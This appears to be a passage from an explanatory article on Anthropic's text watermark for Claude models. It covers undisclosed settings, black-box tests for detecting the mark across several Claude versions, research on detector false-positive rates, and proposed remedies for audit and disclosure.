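| The mark has no practical effect on quality | The same matched replies, scored by a fixed method | Outsiders, if Anthropic supplies the replies |
| Light editing probably leaves some of the mark, and a full rewrite removes it | A standard set of edits, checked with Claude's own detector | Outsiders, if the detector gives them a score |
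| Nobody can trace the mark to a user | An audit of how Anthropic creates and assigns its keys | An independent auditor |

Without Anthropic's help, outsiders can test only the first two rows on Claude itself. For the others, they have only tests of the published method on open models. Nemecek and colleagues think much of the August dispute arose because people treated evidence about the method as if it settled questions about Claude.

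The missing detector affects Anthropic's critics too. Someone posted a tool on GitHub that supposedly removes the watermark, and it collected more than ten thousand stars (the site's version of bookmarks) within a week of the announcement. Nobody had published evidence that it worked. Some organisations have since gained access to the detection API, but Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still couldn't test a text in late November.

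### What Anthropic has not disclosed

An outside tester has to guess at most of the watermark's settings, and a wrong guess can make a working mark look absent. Anthropic has not published:

- the length of the window, which determines how many preceding tokens a tester must control
- the number of tournament rounds and the number of candidates in each match
- the number of keys, how often Anthropic replaces them and which models or customers share them
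- the rules for repeated phrases, including whether a phrase in the user's prompt counts as already used
- any entropy threshold below which Claude's software leaves tokens unmarked, and how much of Claude's text falls below it
- the detector's scoring method, its threshold, its minimum text length and the unmarked texts Anthropic used to set it up

### How to look for a watermark without the key

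*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of tests that need only ordinary prompts and replies. In one test, the tester asks a model to finish a sentence with one of four words, such as four fruits. The tester varies the opening of the sentence and, separately, the tokens just before the choice.

Any model picks some of the four words more often than others, and which ones may depend on how the sentence opens. A keyed watermark also changes the words' probabilities, in a way that depends only on the last few tokens. It might make "kiwis" more likely after one ending and less likely after another, whatever the opening was. The tester combines ten openings with nine endings and samples each of the 90 combinations several times. If the same endings raise or lower the same word's frequency under most of the openings, a key may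 be responsible. To check whether chance could explain the pattern, the tester shuffles the results many times and counts how often the shuffled results are at least as consistent across openings as the real ones.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried their tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. According to Desyatirikov, they found no watermark, but none of the companies had said its model had one. Anthropic's announcement made it possible to try the tests on a commercial model whose maker says its text is watermarked.

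### Why the standard test found nothing

Desyatirikov, a researcher at ITMO University in St Petersburg, tested Claude Fable 5.1 between 6 and 13 September. The standard test found no watermark in any of ten configurations, though one was uninformative because Fable nearly always picked the same word.

This test can miss a working watermark. Desyatirikov showed this by comparing three versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without a watermark, one with the public SynthID-Text software, and one in which that software also treated every phrase in the prompt as already used. The test easily detected the watermark in the second version, but it couldn't distinguish the third version, whose watermark was also active, from the unmarked model.

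The reason is repeated context masking, which leaves a token unmarked when the tokens before it have already occurred. The standard test has the model copy the end of the sentence from the prompt. If the software counts tokens in the prompt as having already occurred, it leaves the word that the test measures unmarked, and collecting more replies doesn't help. A company might have a good reason to count the prompt, since this avoids marking text that a user wrote and the model only copied. The experiment doesn't show that Anthropic does this.

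The test can also miss a very faint watermark. When the open model's watermark used a single tournament round, the test detected it in 7% of trials with 100 replies per combination and 13% with 1,000. When the watermark used two rounds, the test detected it in every trial with ten replies per combination.

Desyatirikov's first two attempts to improve the test failed because they detected the models' own habits. One flagged the unmarked open model because mentioning a digit in the request changed the model's preferred fruit. The other had the model choose a fruit twice in the same reply. This test was right about all three versions of the open model, but it flagged both Fable and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no text watermark at the time. Neither Claude model ever picked the same fruit twice, and the wording of the request had already affected the first pick. Fable chose bananas first in 42%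 of replies to one wording and 13% to the other. A test that works on an open model can therefore fail on Claude, so an auditor also needs an unmarked Claude model for comparison.

### The redesigned test

In the final version, the model had to compose the end of the sentence instead of copying it. The nine endings were long numbers that differed only in the last digit, so the model had little else to react to.

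Desyatirikov measured how much the share of each model's most frequent word varied between endings, after allowing for differences between openings. For Fable, the gap between the highest and lowest endings was 57 percentage points. Fable chose "kiwis" about 70% of the time after two of the endings and about 20% after three others. The gap was much smaller for the two Claude models without a text watermark, at 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 points for Sonnet 5.

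In the main statistical test, which Desyatirikov had chosen in advance, the probability of chance producing such a consistent pattern was at most about 1 in 2,000. Another way of estimating the noise in the data gave weaker evidence, with a probability of up to 5.5%.

The verdict under Desyatirikov's plan was still "inconclusive", because the plan allowed a positive verdict only if refusals didn't cluster by ending, and they did. Fable refused 44% of the requests, apparently because the prompts triggered a safety filter. In the first round, refusals ranged from 78 for one ending to 177 for another. If the filter tended to block requests that would have led to a particular fruit, it could have created the pattern by itself.

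By 8 November, Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as marked, so Desyatirikov sent them the same prompts again and added two newer models. None of the four refused a request. A 1 in the last column of this table would mean that the share of "kiwis" rose and fell with exactly the same endings as in Fable's replies.

| Model | Month | Listed as marked | Shift between endings | Correlation with Fable's pattern |
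| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 0.57 | – |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.39 | 0.89 |

A correlation of about 0.5 across only nine endings is not statistically significant, and it means little when the shift is so small. Under the rules Desyatirikov set before the re-check, Sonnet 5.5 showed the shift and Haiku 4.5 did not. The results for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 were inconclusive.

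### Watermark, habit or refusals?

Desyatirikov leaves three explanations open: a watermark, Fable's own preference for certain words after certain digits, and the refusals.

Refusals are the least convincing explanation, because Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 showed much the same pattern without refusing anything. Even on Fable, the shift was 0.55 among the combinations with refusal rates below 30%.

The possibility that Fable's shift comes from its own preference rather than a watermark is harder to dismiss. Desyatirikov ran the redesigned test on a larger open model, Qwen3-8B, and found a shift of 0.59 without a watermark and 0.86 with one. Fable's shift of 0.57 therefore isn't evidence of a watermark by itself, because an unmarked model can react just as strongly to the last digit of a number.

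But a preference doesn't explain the change in Sonnet 5. It showed almost no shift in September, and after Anthropic listed it as marked, it reacted to the same prompts in nearly the same way as Fable. In another run, Desyatirikov changed the numbers' earlier digits and kept the last ones. Fable's pattern changed too, as it should if a key is involved, because the key works on all the tokens in its window. This run is weaker evidence, because Fable refused 37% of the requests and the main statistical test found nothing.

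The watermark is the best explanation, and Desyatirikov also favours it. The main difficulty is Haiku 4.5, which showed no shift in November although Anthropic listed it as marked. It copied the long number correctly in only 46% of its replies, which may have blurred any pattern, but Desyatirikov leaves the result unexplained. Anthropic's warning about changed temperature settings doesn't apply, because Desyatirikov used the defaults. Anthropic may also have changed something else about Sonnet 5 between the two tests.

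If the pattern comes from the watermark, Anthropic isn't using a fresh key for each request, and the four models with similar patterns probably share keys. The audit didn't compare customers, so it doesn't show whether they all have the same key.

Desyatirikov has asked Anthropic for access to the detector, which could confirm that these replies are marked but not that the mark caused the shift. Gloaguen and colleagues also published tests for two other families of watermark, but Desyatirikov didn't run those tests on Claude.

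### Can a detector keep its promised error rate?

Even a conclusive audit of this kind would not show how often Anthropic's detector wrongly flags unmarked text. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined these false positives for several published watermarks, including SynthID-Text. They tested each watermark with 1,000 different keys on up to 10,000 unmarked passages from each of 12 collections of text.

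They point out that a false-positive rate of 1% is often an average over all possible keys, while a company uses one particular key. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a company with one of the bad keys will wrongly flag 10% of human texts.

Bad keys exist because people reuse phrases, and a key gives a common phrase the same score every time. SynthID-Text's four-token window limits the problem because a four-token sequence recurs less often than a single word. When the score was a plain average and the target false-positive rate was 1%, at most 5.1% of keys had a rate above 1.5% on any collection.

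The trained detector did much worse. It has no formula for its threshold, so Dao and colleagues set one for each key using 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. The detector worked well on other passages from the same source. On Python code, every key wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of the unmarked samples, and the average key flagged more than a third. Practically every key failed on about half of the collections, and the rest caused almost no trouble. Thresholds also became less reliable as the gap in years grew between the texts used to set them and the texts being tested.

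When every key fails, the cause is the kind of text, not an unlucky key. An operator could reduce the problem by setting separate thresholds for code, essays and other types of writing, but some texts would still be unlike any of the samples used to set them. Dao and colleagues suspect that the detectors in use are versions of the trained one, but they can't confirm it. If Anthropic uses the plain average, the detector's error rate should be much steadier.

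For detectors that do have a formula, Dao and colleagues recommend a far stricter threshold. To promise a false-flag rate of at most 1%, the operator sets the average rate over all keys at 0.0025%. No more than one key in 200 can then have a rate above 0.5%, because more would push the average too high. The chance of having one of those keys (at most 0.5%) and the chance of a false flag from any other key (at most 0.5%) add up to at most 1%. With the plain average and passages of 1,000 tokens, the stricter threshold lowered the share of marked texts detected from 97.8% to 93.4%, and no key's false-flag rate exceeded 1.5% on any collection. Detection falls more for shorter passages.

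Dao and colleagues also want developers of future watermarks to report error rates for many keys and several kinds of text, results for a single key, and the texts used to set the threshold. Anthropic has published none of this for Claude. OpenAI hasn't released its text detector either, but its technical report on its text watermark, textGrain, was detailed enough for Dao and colleagues to build a copy.

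### Five proposed remedies

Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies. Anthropic could carry out the first two on its own, but the others also depend on auditors, regulators or other AI companies.

| Remedy | Position in early December |
| --- | --- |
| Release matched replies with and without the mark, and a detector that reports its score and thresholds | No matched replies; detector in private preview |
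| Disclose the configuration, the strength of the mark and any entropy threshold | Not disclosed |
| Let accredited auditors examine the keys and the detector, and give people a way to dispute a match that doesn't depend on the company alone | No published audit of the keys |
| Agree on a standard test, with results for each language and type of content | No detailed standard when Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September |
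| Create a common interface for every company's detector | Code of Practice deadline of 2 February 2027 |

Matched marked and unmarked replies are probably the easiest to supply. OpenAI's API customers can presumably generate both, since the watermark is optional for them. For a few months, Claude's customers could have saved replies from an older model before it was marked and compared them with later ones, although other changes to the model might have affected the results. By 3 December, Anthropic listed every model in its table as marked, so outsiders can no longer collect new unmarked replies under the default settings.

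Researchers disagree about whether disclosing the settings would help attackers. Nemecek and colleagues think disclosure wouldn't make removal easier, because paraphrasing works without any knowledge of the settings. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that knowing which scheme a model uses can help people remove or forge its watermark. Forgery is the stronger reason for caution, because paraphrasing can't add Claude's watermark to text Claude didn't write. Anthropic could give the settings to an auditor in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the auditor's conclusions.

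Auditors already examine key management in other security-critical fields, but Nemecek and colleagues found no body accredited to do it for AI watermarks.

Delbianco and colleagues suggest that a standard test could produce a certificate, which a company would publish before releasing a watermark. The certificate would state the text lengths, languages and kinds of editing tested, with the error rates for each. The company would then keep checking the detector and adjust it as people's writing changed. Dao and colleagues advise against setting thresholds from sample texts, as this method does, where a false accusation would be seriously harmful. Regular adjustment would help with gradual changes in writing, but not with a type of text missing from the samples. If the Code of Practice proves inadequate, the AI Act allows the European Commission to make binding rules on marking and detection.

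Since August, Anthropic has opened the private preview of its detector, released a public checker for files, and published a table of marked models with a warning about certain settings. It has not released data from the internal quality tests it mentioned in its August post. Anthropic also promised in its help article to publish "more detailed technical guidance". ChatGPT Is Eating the World quoted that promise on 11 August, and it was still in the article on 3 December.
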